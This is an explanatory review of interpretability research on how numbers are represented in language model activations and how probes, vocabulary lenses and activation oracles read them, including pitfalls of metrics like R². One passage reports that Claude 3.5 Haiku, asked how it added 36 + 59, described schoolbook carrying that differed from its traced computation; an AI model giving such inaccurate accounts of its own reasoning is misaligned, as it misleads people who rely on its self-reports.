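# Reading numbers from the internal states of AI systems: how it is done and how far the readings can be trusted

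## What does it mean to read a number out of an AI system?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. It converts the text into long lists of numbers, passes these lists through a fixed series of calculations, and turns the result back into words. Some of the intermediate lists encode quantities, such as one of the numbers in an addition problem, or the sum before the model has written any of it. Reading a number out of an AI system means recovering such a quantity from a list. This is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained systems. Much of the work on reading numbers uses addition because anyone can check the answer.

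### Tokens, layers and activations

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or digits from a fixed list called the vocabulary. How a number splits into tokens depends on the model. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, gives every digit its own token, so 327 takes three tokens (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025, *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*). Meta's Llama-3-8B has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 1000 (Yan, 2026, *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*). Longer numbers still take several tokens. The closely related Llama 3.1 8B splits them into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7 (*IGC*, 2025, a paper on building a calculator into a language model).

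How a number is split into tokens affects how well a model calculates. *Tokenization counts* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did arithmetic much better when commas forced them to group digits from the right. The split also matters for reading numbers out of a model, because a seven-digit number may not be stored whole in any one place.

Each token has a position, and at each position the model keeps a vector, an ordered list of a few thousand numbers in models of this size. This running vector is the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares it to a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. A layer is one stage of the calculation (Llama-3-8B has 32), and it changes the vectors by addition. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, writes the step as

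hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Gₗ(hₗ₋₁)

where hₗ stands for the vectors after layer l and Gₗ for everything that layer computes. Two components do the computing. Attention moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes information within one position. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix, converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine what the model writes next.

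An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position while processing an input. A ten-token prompt in a 32-layer model therefore produces 320 activations, and anyone reading a number from the model has to choose which of them to use.

### One sum on its way through a transformer

Llama-3-8B can answer the prompt "Calculate: 152+271 = " with the single token 423. To locate the answer within the model on such sums, Yan overwrote some of the activations in one run with those from a run on a different sum. Up to layer 16, overwriting every position except the last made the model give the other sum's answer about 99% of the time, while overwriting only the last position never did. From layer 17 onward, the pattern reversed completely. So the answer depends on the activations at the earlier positions, including the operands, in the first half of the network, and on a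 single vector at the end of the prompt in the second half.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, reached much the same conclusion by instead blocking routes that information takes through the model. On sums of three numbers, Llama-3-8B needed to move information to the last position in only two middle layers. A version restricted to those transfers kept 99.5% of the full model's correct answers. On plain two-number sums it kept 85%, so the restricted version leaves out part of how the full model adds.

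In the instruction-tuned version of the same model, Yan trained small functions to pick the correct sum from a narrow range, such as 500 to 509, using the model's internal states at different layers. They did little better than guessing up to layer 8, improved steeply around layer 16 and were almost always right from layer 19. The correct answer first reached the top of the model's own vocabulary scores between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30. So for several layers, the sum could be read from the internal states even though the model's output step would not yet have produced it.

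A model can also compute a sum in separate parts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 + 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, the other determined that it ended in 5, and the model combined these results to get 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

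### Five numbers that can differ

So even a short sum involves several numbers that a reader might confuse. In the table, the target model is the system under study, and an interpreter is any tool outside that model's own computation that turns an activation into a claim a person can read. The right-hand column uses an invented example in which a model is given 47 + 38 and writes 75. The next part works through this example.

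| Term | Meaning | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| True value | The correct answer | 85 |
| Encoded number | A number that someone can recover from an activation, whether or not the model makes use of it | Unknown |
| Used number | A number in an activation that changes the model's later computation when someone changes it | Unknown |
| Stated number | The number that the model writes, as an answer or as a report about itself | 75 |
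| Reading | The number that an interpreter gives for an activation | 85 |

The gap between what a model encodes and what it uses is the least intuitive. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) has a good example. The researchers gave Mistral-7B the sum 5678 + 1234, which it processes one digit at a time. At the digit 7, the activation encodes the number so far, 567. They replaced that activation with one from a run in which the first number was 9999. If the model had used the whole encoded number, the swap should have turned 5678 into 9998. The model instead answered 6932, which is 5698 + 1234, so only the single digit at that position affected the answer.

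### The invented case: 47 + 38

Suppose a model answers 47 + 38 with 75. Researchers then apply a probe, a small function trained to predict a chosen quantity from activations, to the activation at the equals sign, and the probe gives 85. The model may have held the correct sum and lost it before producing its answer. But the activation may contain only 47 and 38, with the probe doing the addition. The probe may also have produced 85 by chance.

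A single reading could be right by luck, but a few hundred readings can rule that out. Sun and colleagues in effect tested this case on a real model. They collected 800 three-digit additions from Gemma 2 2B, chosen so that the model was wrong on about half, and trained separate probes for the first digit that the model wrote and for the first digit of the correct answer. Both kinds of probe passed 90% accuracy in the late layers, where blind guessing among ten digits would give 10%. A probe that picked up only the written digit would therefore have matched the correct one only about half the time. To pass 90% overall, the probe for the correct digit had to be right on at least 80% of the problems that the model got wrong.

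Sun and colleagues also tested whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. They trained probes at layer 5 to recover the operands. These probes read the individual digits with accuracies between 88% and 100%, yet no probe could read the correct sum well that early. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have been able to compute the sum from the operands at that layer. This is evidence against the idea but doesn't rule it out, since later layers might hold the same operands in a form that is easier for a small function to add. Sun and colleagues think it most plausible that a probe sharpens partial, noisy information about the result, which the model's own output step fails to decode fully.

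Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an account of what such partial information could look like. They studied sums of three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, and also found the correct digit and the written digit readable from the same activation. In each column the correct digit s follows from the column's raw sum r and the incoming carry c:

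s ≡ r + c (mod 10)

In the tens column of 47 + 38, r is 4 + 3 = 7 and c is 1, so the digit should be 8. If the model loses the carry, the digit becomes 7 and the answer is exactly 75. On their account, the model holds a blurred estimate of how much the columns to the right contribute, here (7 + 8)/10 = 1.5, rather than a clean 0 or 1. The carry is the whole-number part of this estimate, so an error occurs when noise pushes the estimate across a whole number.

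By that reckoning, the invented error would be unusual, because 1.5 is halfway between two whole numbers. A sum like 47 + 33, where the ones add up to exactly 10, should go wrong more easily. "The model held 85 and lost it" would also be too simple a description if the activation contained a 7 and an unreliable carry, which the probe combined better than the output step did.

Two kinds of evidence would support the stronger claim that the model had the right sum. The first is a probe reading of 85 in earlier layers that changes to 75 in later ones. The second comes from an intervention, in which researchers deliberately change the part of the activation that the probe reads. If the written answer changes accordingly, the model was using that number. If the answer stays at 75 whatever change they make there, the model encoded 85 but did not use it.

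### Three families of interpreter

Trained probes are the oldest and simplest family of methods. A researcher runs the target model on many inputs for which the quantity is known, stores the activations, and fits a function that predicts the quantity from the activation. The function is often linear, meaning that it multiplies each entry of the activation vector by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant. The researcher then tests it on inputs that weren't used in the fitting. Probes take little compute, and what they measure is precisely defined, but each one measures a single quantity, which someone must choose in advance and supply correct values for. A probe also returns a value for any activation, so one trained to read sums will return a sum even when the input is a poem.

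Vocabulary lenses do not require a list of correct answers. The logit lens takes an activation from the middle of the network and applies the model's own unembedding step to it, skipping the remaining layers. This produces a ranking of the vocabulary, and a number near the top, such as "85", is taken as the reading. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which first corrects for how later layers would transform the activation on average, across a thousand prompts. This makes earlier layers more legible, though readings from roughly the first third of the network are still noise. Both lenses can show only tokens in the model's vocabulary, so they can show 85 whole if the model has a token for it, but only an 8 or a 5 if the model splits numbers into digits.

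The newest family uses language models to describe activations in words. The activation oracles developed in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) are models that receive another model's activations in place of some of their input tokens, along with a question in plain English. They were trained on about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions about a text and predicting the words around a given position. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), pairs one model that describes an activation with another that tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close rebuild. Such tools can bring up things nobody thought to ask about, but they can also produce fluent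 sentences that are false.

### Why numbers make a good test

Suppose an oracle is given the activations for 47 + 38 and answers that the model is working through an arithmetic problem. This is true, but it would be true of any other sum. Vague answers like this are common. The LessWrong post *current activation oracles are hard to use* tested the published oracle for a Qwen model on problems in mathematics, physics and logic, and a second language model graded 49.4% of the replies as vague or generic. The abstract of the conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, describes the replies as often "vague to the point of being unfalsifiable". *Building Better Activation Oracles* has since reported modest improvements from better training data.

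Specific descriptions raise a different problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims from their autoencoders tended to fit the theme of the text. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. The grader has to decide whether to count that as nearly right or as wrong.

A numerical reading leaves much less room for generous grading, because its error can be measured. A reading of 84 is off by one if the true value is 85. In the LessWrong tests, the oracle had to give the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target model wrote it. It kept returning 10 and 12, including on problems whose answers were 138 and −8369.

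How accurate a reading seems depends on how accuracy is measured. The readings from Zhu and colleagues' linear probes correlated very strongly with the true values, yet fewer than half fell within 1% of the right number. Even a correct reading may only recover nearby input text, a failing known as text inversion. This may be what happens when an interpreter reports 47 from an activation a few tokens after "47". The sum, 85, is the better target because it appears nowhere in the prompt.

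## In what form do language models hold numbers?

A language model's activation could represent a number such as 347 in several ways. It could lie at some point along a direction that runs from small numbers to large ones. It could contain the digits 3, 4 and 7 separately. Or it could represent the number roughly as a clock represents the time, with one hand going round quickly and another slowly. Researchers have found evidence for all of these forms, sometimes in the same model. Each form requires a different function to recover the number, because the activation changes with the number in a different way.

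### A line ordered by size

Zhu and colleagues looked for a direction along which numbers lie in order of size. They used 9,000 addition problems, with operands of 2 to 10 digits, on Mistral-7B and two LLaMA-2 models. Because the operands covered such a wide range, they fitted their linear probes to the base-2 logarithm of each number and not to the number itself:

log₂ x ≈ w · h + b

Here x is the number, h is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. An increase of 1 on this scale doubles x.

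The readings could correlate so strongly with the true values, even though fewer than half came within 1%, because the scale is logarithmic. Operands between 10 and 10 billion span about 30 units of log₂, and a 1% error is only 0.014 of a unit, so a probe can put the numbers in nearly perfect order and still miss most of them by several percent.

Some of that order comes from length alone, meaning the number of digits. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the probe gave nearly the same reading for all numbers of the same length. By layer 10 the readings followed the true values closely, and by layer 30 they had become noisy again. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model starts with a rough estimate from the length and refines it. They also trained probes to predict a random number that had the same length as the operands but did not appear in the prompt. These probes did clearly worse, so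 the original ones were detecting more than length.

The researchers also tried small neural networks as probes. These did no better than linear probes, and the researchers take this as evidence that the encoding is linear or nearly so. The result is weaker evidence against a wave-like encoding, because a small network trained on about 7,000 examples could easily miss a pattern that repeats every ten numbers across a range of billions.

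When Mistral-7B's activations were pushed along the probe's direction in layers 14 to 19, the model wrote a larger answer 73% of the time. Any larger answer counted as a success, so the test shows that the direction affects the size of the result, but not that the model keeps an exact value there.

### Linear or logarithmic?

The title of Zhu and colleagues' paper says that models encode numbers "linearly", which readers can easily take to mean that the numbers are evenly spaced. The distance from 10 to 20 equals the distance from 910 to 920 on an evenly spaced line, but on a logarithmic line it equals the distance from 500 to 1000, because both steps double the number.

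AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, tested the spacing of numbers in six models. They prompted each model to repeat a number, choosing numbers near successive powers of ten, and recorded the activation just before the answer. They then looked for a line in these activations using principal component analysis (PCA) and partial least squares (PLS). PCA finds the direction in which the activations vary most, without using the numbers themselves. PLS uses the true numbers to find the direction that follows them best.

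They summarised the spacing with a factor β, the ratio of each gap between successive powers of ten to the gap before it. β is 1 if the gaps are equal, which means the spacing is logarithmic, and would be 10 if the numbers themselves were evenly spaced.

| Model | Order kept along the PCA line (1 = perfect) | β with PCA | β with PLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
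| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 |

With PCA, the spacing is much closer to logarithmic than to even in every model, although the numbers are barely in order in Llama-3.1-8B. With PLS, β is higher in every model, and Mistral's value is so uncertain (plus or minus 8) that it is compatible with even spacing. An activation has thousands of entries, so it can contain one direction with compressed spacing and another with more even spacing. Whether the spacing looks linear or logarithmic therefore depends partly on how the researcher chose the direction.

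AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the test with strings of random letters, matched in length to the numbers. The main direction explained less of the variation for letters (16% to 24%) than for numbers (31% to 60%). But in Mistral-7B and Pythia-2.8B the letter strings also fell into order, with a score of 0.89 in both. Random strings have no size apart from their length, so part of the number line in these two models may be a count of tokens.

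Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tried to settle the dispute with methods from psychophysics, the study of how perceived size relates to actual size. Weber's law holds that the smallest difference people can notice is proportional to the quantity itself, as a logarithmic scale would predict. Cacioli took 26 numbers between 1 and 1000 and measured the distance between the activations for every pair. In the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14% to 32%. The logarithmic scale also fit better in all 16 of the later layers tested in both Llama and Mistral.

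Cacioli reconciles these results by proposing that the number line is logarithmic overall but close to linear over short ranges, where a linear probe can work well. Logarithmic scales do behave this way. Halfway between 100 and 110 on a logarithmic scale is 104.9, almost the same as the ordinary midpoint of 105, but halfway between 100 and 1000 is 316, far below the ordinary midpoint of 550.

Zhu and colleagues fitted linear probes to the logarithms of numbers throughout. Cacioli's paper mistakenly describes them as finding that linear targets worked better than logarithmic ones, but "linear" referred to their probes. There was therefore less to reconcile than Cacioli supposed. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) also reports strong results on synthetic data from linear probes fitted to log₂ values in Mistral-7B. These findings all point to a compressed scale over wide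 ranges.

Cacioli also estimated how much of the variation in distance was due to size and how much to digits. The logarithm of the number accounted for 55% to 63%, and "digit count" for 8% to 15%. Cacioli concludes that digit structure is real but secondary. However, digit count here means the length of the number, which is the same for 347 and 812, so the comparison cannot show whether the activation for 347 contains the digits 3, 4 and 7.

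The choice of test numbers makes this problem worse. Of the 17 numbers from 10 upwards, 16 end in zero, so their last digit barely varies. Cacioli planned a separate test for repeating patterns only if the smooth curves fitted badly, and did not run it because they fitted well enough.

To test whether Llama uses the logarithmic line, Cacioli shifted activations along it while the model chose the larger of two quantities, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At layer 5, the shift affected the choice about four times as much as shifts in random directions did. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it had little more effect than a random shift. The direction is uncertain, because Cacioli fitted 4,096 weights to only 26 numbers, and many different directions would fit those perfectly.

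### Separate digits

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began by examining the mistakes that models make. On sums of seven numbers, most of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit, often not the last. If the model held a number as a point on a line, noise should instead produce answers that are slightly too high or too low.

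They also asked the model which of two numbers was larger, using pairs below 1000 that differed in a single digit.

| Digit that differs | Correct | Incorrect | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 4,232 | 259 | 6% |
| Tens | 4,351 | 140 | 3% |
| Hundreds | 4,054 | 356 | 8% |

The model made more errors on pairs of numbers that differed in the hundreds than on pairs that differed only in the units. If it held numbers on a line ordered by size, the pairs that differed only in the units should have been the hardest, because 121 is much closer to 122 than to 221 on such a line.

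Levy and Geva trained a separate probe for each digit. These probes place the ten digits around a circle, 36 degrees apart, so that 9 is next to 0. Each probe predicts two coordinates from the activation, and the angle gives the digit. On held-out numbers up to 2000, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. The same method reached 67% and 72% in base 5, and never exceeded 16% in other small bases. Probes that placed all the numbers on a single circle of 2000 steps recovered the exact value at most about 1% of the time.

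The success in Mistral is not very surprising, since Mistral gives each digit its own token. But Llama 3 treats 347 as a single token, so it must have learned the digits from how numbers appear in text.

To test whether Llama uses these digits, Levy and Geva gave it prompts of the form "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model wrote exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A comparable shift along a line representing the number's size produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The digits therefore affect the output, but the low rate of exact matches means the model may also hold redundant copies of the number in other forms, a possibility Levy and Geva accept.

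They also suggest why digits would be useful. Noise of 1% may turn 120 into 121 if the model stores the number as a position on a line, but it is too small to turn any digit into its neighbour if the model stores each digit separately.

Wen and colleagues found that in the last layer of Qwen3-8B, during addition, the digits from 0 to 9 lie in a nearly straight sequence rather than a circle, with continuous paths between neighbours. They examined the state just before the model writes a digit, whereas Levy and Geva examined numbers in the input, so both results could be right.

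### Waves and circles

A wave is a pattern that repeats at regular intervals, and its period is the length of the interval. A wave of period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. A wave of period 10 has the same value for all numbers that share a last digit. Fourier analysis breaks a complicated pattern into such waves.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, which they had trained further on sums of numbers up to 260. They converted the output of each attention and MLP component into scores for possible answers. For 15 + 93, one component in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, while others raised the scores of numbers near 108. They also broke the final scores down into waves (Fourier components), and the five strongest, added together, were enough to single out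 108.

The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Zhou and colleagues removed different waves to see what each group contributed:

- Removing the long waves from the MLP components cut accuracy from 99.7% to 35.9%. The model tended to be wrong by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still correct.
- Removing the short waves from the attention components cut accuracy to 78.4%. The errors were now smaller than 6, so the model had roughly the right size but the wrong last digit.

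The four short periods equal 10 divided by 1, 2, 4 and 5, which suggests that the waves may come from the digit form rather than be an alternative to it. Any pattern that repeats every ten numbers breaks down into waves whose periods are 10 divided by a whole number, so a model that merely marked the last digit would produce such waves too. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports the same peaks in transformers, other language models and older word vectors, although only some of these systems cleanly encode a number's remainder after division. A peak in the Fourier analysis is therefore weak evidence that a probe can recover the digit.

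Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the waves with a line. They modelled the activation for a number a as

h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a table of fitted weights C. Each cosine and sine pair goes round a circle as a increases, while the first term moves steadily along a line. Together they trace a helix, like the thread of a screw, although this one turns at four speeds at once.

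They tested the formula on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. While the model worked on one sum, they inserted the helix's version of a different first operand and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. It rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activation. The circles without the line raised it by 6.83, so most of what the model needs for addition is in the circles. A smooth polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09.

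The helix did less well on other tasks. On multiplication by 1.5, it scored 5.16, while a general PCA summary of the same size scored 6.65. It also scored lower than PCA on division by 5 and on solving x − a = 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the activations may contain structure that the helix misses.

Circles make addition simple, because adding numbers means adding their angles. To add 47 and 38 on the circle of period 10, start with their last digits, 7 and 8, which lie at 252 and 288 degrees. These angles sum to 540 degrees, one full turn past 180 degrees, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 85. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in this way, combining the helices of the two numbers into a new helix for the sum.

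### The number 347 on three circles

Suppose a model held 347 on circles of period 10, 100 and 1000. These periods are illustrative, and the studies above found a somewhat different set. The angle on each circle is the remainder after dividing 347 by the period, taken as a fraction of the period and multiplied by 360 degrees.

| Period | Remainder | Angle | Effect of a 1-degree error |
|---|---|---|---|
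| 10 | 7 | 252° | about 0.03 units |
| 100 | 47 | 169.2° | about 0.28 units |
| 1000 | 347 | 124.92° | about 2.8 units |

The circle of period 1000 gives only the rough size of a number, and the circle of period 10 gives only its last digit. Combining the circles can recover the exact number even when each reading is slightly off. Suppose the number is 347 and every angle comes out 5 degrees too high. The circles of period 1000, 100 and 10 then give 361, 48.4 and 7.1. The 7.1 still rounds to 7, the number nearest to 48.4 that ends in 7 is 47, and the number nearest to 361 that ends in 47 is 347, the correct number.

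This method works as long as each angle is off by less than 18 degrees. An exact reading from the circle of period 1000 alone would require an error below 0.18 degrees, a hundred times smaller. Levy and Geva failed to recover whole values using a circle of 2000 steps, where an exact reading needs an error below 0.09 degrees. A probe could miss the exact value almost every time on that circle and still give a good estimate of the number's size.

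The example also shows where separate digits and waves differ. In Levy and Geva's form, the digits 3, 4 and 7 lie at 108, 144 and 252 degrees. The angle for the 7 is the same as on the circle of period 10. But the angle for the tens digit stays at 144 degrees for every number from 340 to 349, while the angle on the circle of period 100 moves from 144 to 176.4 degrees. Comparing activations for these ten numbers would be one way to tell the two forms apart.

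### When similar digits pass for similar values

An activation for 347 may resemble one for 247 because the numbers share two digits rather than because they are close in value. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) measured how much models mix up these two kinds of similarity. They asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, then compared the ratings with the distance between the numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale and with their edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other. By edit distance, 100 is one change from 200, while 199 is three changes away, the maximum for two three-digit numbers.

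On average, the logarithmic distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings and the edit distance alone about 21%. Together they explained 73%. Telling the models to treat the numbers as integers reduced the influence of the digits but did not remove it.

The mixture of numerical and string similarity also appears inside the model. Marjieh and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B to predict the numerical distance between two numbers. Its readings had a correlation of 0.917 with that distance and 0.393 with the edit distance between the numbers' digit strings. Some of the correlation with edit distance is expected, because numbers close in value often share their first digits. But the readings also showed visible traces of string similarity beyond the main numerical pattern.

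The confusion can affect decisions. In one test, models had to choose which of two chemical concentrations, 685 or 791 parts per million, was closer to a target of 785. The answer is 791, but 685 shares two digits with the target. On three-digit problems of this kind, Llama-3.1-8B chose wrongly 36.9% of the time, Llama-3.1-70B 11.4%, and GPT-4o 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, Llama-3.1-8B's error rate rose to 47%.

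Testing a probe only on neighbours such as 785 and 786 will not reveal this problem, because these numbers are close in value and also share most of their digits. Better test pairs are 785 and 685, which differ in only one digit but are 100 apart, and 199 and 200, which are 1 apart but have no digits in common.

### Which findings fit together

A model can represent a number's rough size along a line and also hold precise information about its last digit. The helix contains both, and in Zhou and colleagues' experiments the model lost one while keeping the other. A model may also use different parts of the same activation for different tasks. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) found that Qwen compares numbers along a straight line even though its activations also contain a curved structure. Curved forms also appear outside arithmetic. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026)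 recounts that Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps its count of the characters in a line of text on a curve.

The findings conflict over which form is the main one. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) calls waves the "decisively dominant" scheme because a wave-based probe recovers numbers accurately. Cacioli calls the logarithmic line dominant because it explains most of the distance between activations. These are different measures, and a pattern that accounts for little of the distance can still carry the exact last digit. Levy and Geva's stronger claim, that models hold digits *instead of* a value, is hard to reconcile with the evidence for a line.

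Findings also conflict on the shape of that line for small numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the main direction in GPT-J is roughly straight from 0 to 99, with a sharp break at 100. A logarithmic line would put 10 halfway between 1 and 100. Cacioli's argument that a logarithmic line looks straight over short stretches can't explain this result, because the range is too wide. The choice of numbers may explain part of the difference, since 90 of the 100 numbers from 0 to 99 have two digits, while AlQuabeh and colleagues and Cacioli spread theirs over several powers of ten. But the models and layers also differed, so the question remains open.

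### How the wrong form produces a wrong reading

Suppose an activation holds 347 precisely on its digit circles and only roughly on a line. A probe fitted to the line might be off by 0.05 on the log₂ scale, which turns 347 into 359. A researcher could easily conclude that the model has only an approximate number, when the activation also held the exact one in a form the probe couldn't read.

Digit probes can also make a number look more precise than it is in the activation. If the activation contains only "about 350", the probes will still return three digits, such as 347 or 352. To catch this, the researcher needs to know how accurate each digit probe is on activations of the same kind.

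The form also affects how to judge an error. Suppose an interpreter reads 547 instead of 347. If the model holds numbers as points on a line ordered by size, the reading looks like a complete failure, because it is 58% too high. If the model holds each digit separately, the interpreter got only the hundreds digit wrong and read the other two correctly.

Finally, a probe may rely on a form that holds only over part of the range. Because of the break at 100 in GPT-J, there is no reason to expect a line fitted to one- and two-digit numbers to continue smoothly to 347. The probe will still give a number there, and nothing in its output will show that the line no longer fits.

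## How accurately can a trained probe recover a number, and what does its score prove?

A trained probe returns a number whatever the activation contains, so its readings mean little until someone has measured how often they are right. Even a high score can have causes unrelated to what the model has computed.

### Fitting and testing a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Llama-3-8B's activations hold the second number in prompts such as "152+271=". The procedure has five steps.

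1. Choose a layer and a token position, for example layer 10 at the token 271.
2. Run the model on several thousand prompts, and store the activation at that place together with the true number.
3. Set some numbers aside for testing. If 271 is one of them, no prompt with 271 as its second number goes into the training set.
4. Fit the probe. A linear probe gives the reading x̂ = w · h + b, where h is the activation. Fitting means finding the weights w and the constant b that make the squared errors on the training set as small as possible.
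5. Apply the finished probe to the activations for the numbers set aside, and compare its readings with the true values.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. If the researcher sets aside prompts instead of numbers, 271 will appear in both the training and test sets. The probe can then learn to recognise the vector for 271 and return its value without learning any pattern that relates one number to another.

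The choice of layer can also distort the score. Levy and Geva averaged the accuracy of their digit probes over the layers from the third onwards, because the probes did badly before that. In Mistral 7B's best layer, the probes got every number in the validation set right. Someone who tries every layer and reports the best result on the same test numbers will slightly overstate the accuracy, because the best layer is chosen partly by luck. Levy and Geva also tested their probes on Llama 3 8B with the words "zero" to "fifty". The probes had not been trained on number words, and accuracy peaked at 68.6% at layer 14. That peak may be overstated for the same reason, but it shows that the probes picked up more than the appearance of the numerals.

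### R², relative error and exact accuracy

R², the coefficient of determination, compares the probe's errors with those of someone who guesses the average number every time:

R² = 1 − Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ is a true number, x̂ᵢ is its reading and x̄ is the average of the true numbers. Perfect readings give 1, always guessing the average gives 0, and readings worse than that give a negative value. Relative error is the error as a fraction of the true number, |x̂ − x| / x, so a reading of 350 when the true number is 347 has a relative error of 0.9%. Exact accuracy is the share of readings that equal the true number after rounding to the nearest integer.

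These measures can give very different impressions of the same readings. Integers spread evenly over 0 to 999 have a variance of (1000² − 1)/12, or about 83,333. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, their variance is 100, and

R² ≈ 1 − 100/83,333 ≈ 0.999

A reading rounds to the right integer only if its error is smaller than 0.5, a twentieth of the error's standard deviation. That happens about 4% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other error sizes.

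| Standard deviation of the errors | R² | Readings within 1% | Exact accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.95 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.999 | 37% | 4% |
| 1 | 0.99999 | 92% | 38% |
| 0.3 | 0.999999 | 98% | 90% |

Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues found that linear models could reconstruct numbers from language model embeddings with an R² of at least 0.95, but also described "substantial noise". The first row shows that readings with an R² of 0.95 can still be quite inaccurate on this range.

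R² also depends on the range of the numbers. On integers from 0 to 99, errors with a standard deviation of 10 give an R² of only 0.88, although the exact accuracy is still 4%. Two R² values are therefore comparable only if the test numbers had the same spread. Exact accuracy is the right measure of whether a probe can tell 85 from 84.

### The sinusoidal probe

The linear probes of Zhu and colleagues had low exact accuracy, which could mean that models hold numbers imprecisely or that linear probes were the wrong kind to use. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, argue for the second explanation. They studied Meta's Llama 3, Microsoft's Phi 4 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models, which all have one token for each integer from 0 to 999. They probed the input embeddings, the vectors that a model looks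 up for its tokens before the first layer. This gave them 1,000 vectors per model, one for each number.

They compared four probes. The linear probe is the one above, written a · x + b for an embedding x, and the logarithmic probe computes exp(a · x + b) − 1. The sinusoidal probe is

f(x) = (W_out S)ᵀ (W_in x)

S is a fixed table with the heights of many sine and cosine waves at every integer from 0 to 999. The fitted table W_in reduces the embedding to 100 entries, and W_out does the same for the wave heights of each integer. Multiplying the two reduced results gives 1,000 scores, one per integer, and the integer with the highest score is the reading. The fourth probe works the same way but replaces the waves with the binary digits of each integer.

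The fixed table lets the probe read numbers that were not in its training set. The table already contains the wave heights for 347, so the probe can give 347 a score even if it was never trained on the embedding for 347. An ordinary classifier has separate weights for each integer, so it would have had no examples of 347 from which to learn that number's weights.

Kadlčík and colleagues trained on 950 numbers and tested on the other 50, repeating this twenty times so that every number was tested once. Testing on separate numbers mattered even for the linear probe. An embedding in these models has thousands of entries, so a linear probe has more weights than training examples and can fit those examples perfectly even if the embeddings contain no information about the numbers.

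The sinusoidal probe did best overall, with nearly perfect accuracy on most of the models. In Llama 3 1B it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999, an accuracy of 99.6%. It did poorly only on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little regular wave structure.

The result establishes that most of these embeddings contain the exact number and that a sinusoidal probe is a good way to extract it. Kadlčík and colleagues also say it contradicts Zhu and colleagues' finding that models encode numbers linearly. That claim is too strong, because they scored the linear and logarithmic probes by rounding to the nearest integer, and as the table above shows, a probe can follow a line closely and still fail that test nearly every time. The sinusoidal probe also has over a hundred times as many weights as the linear one.

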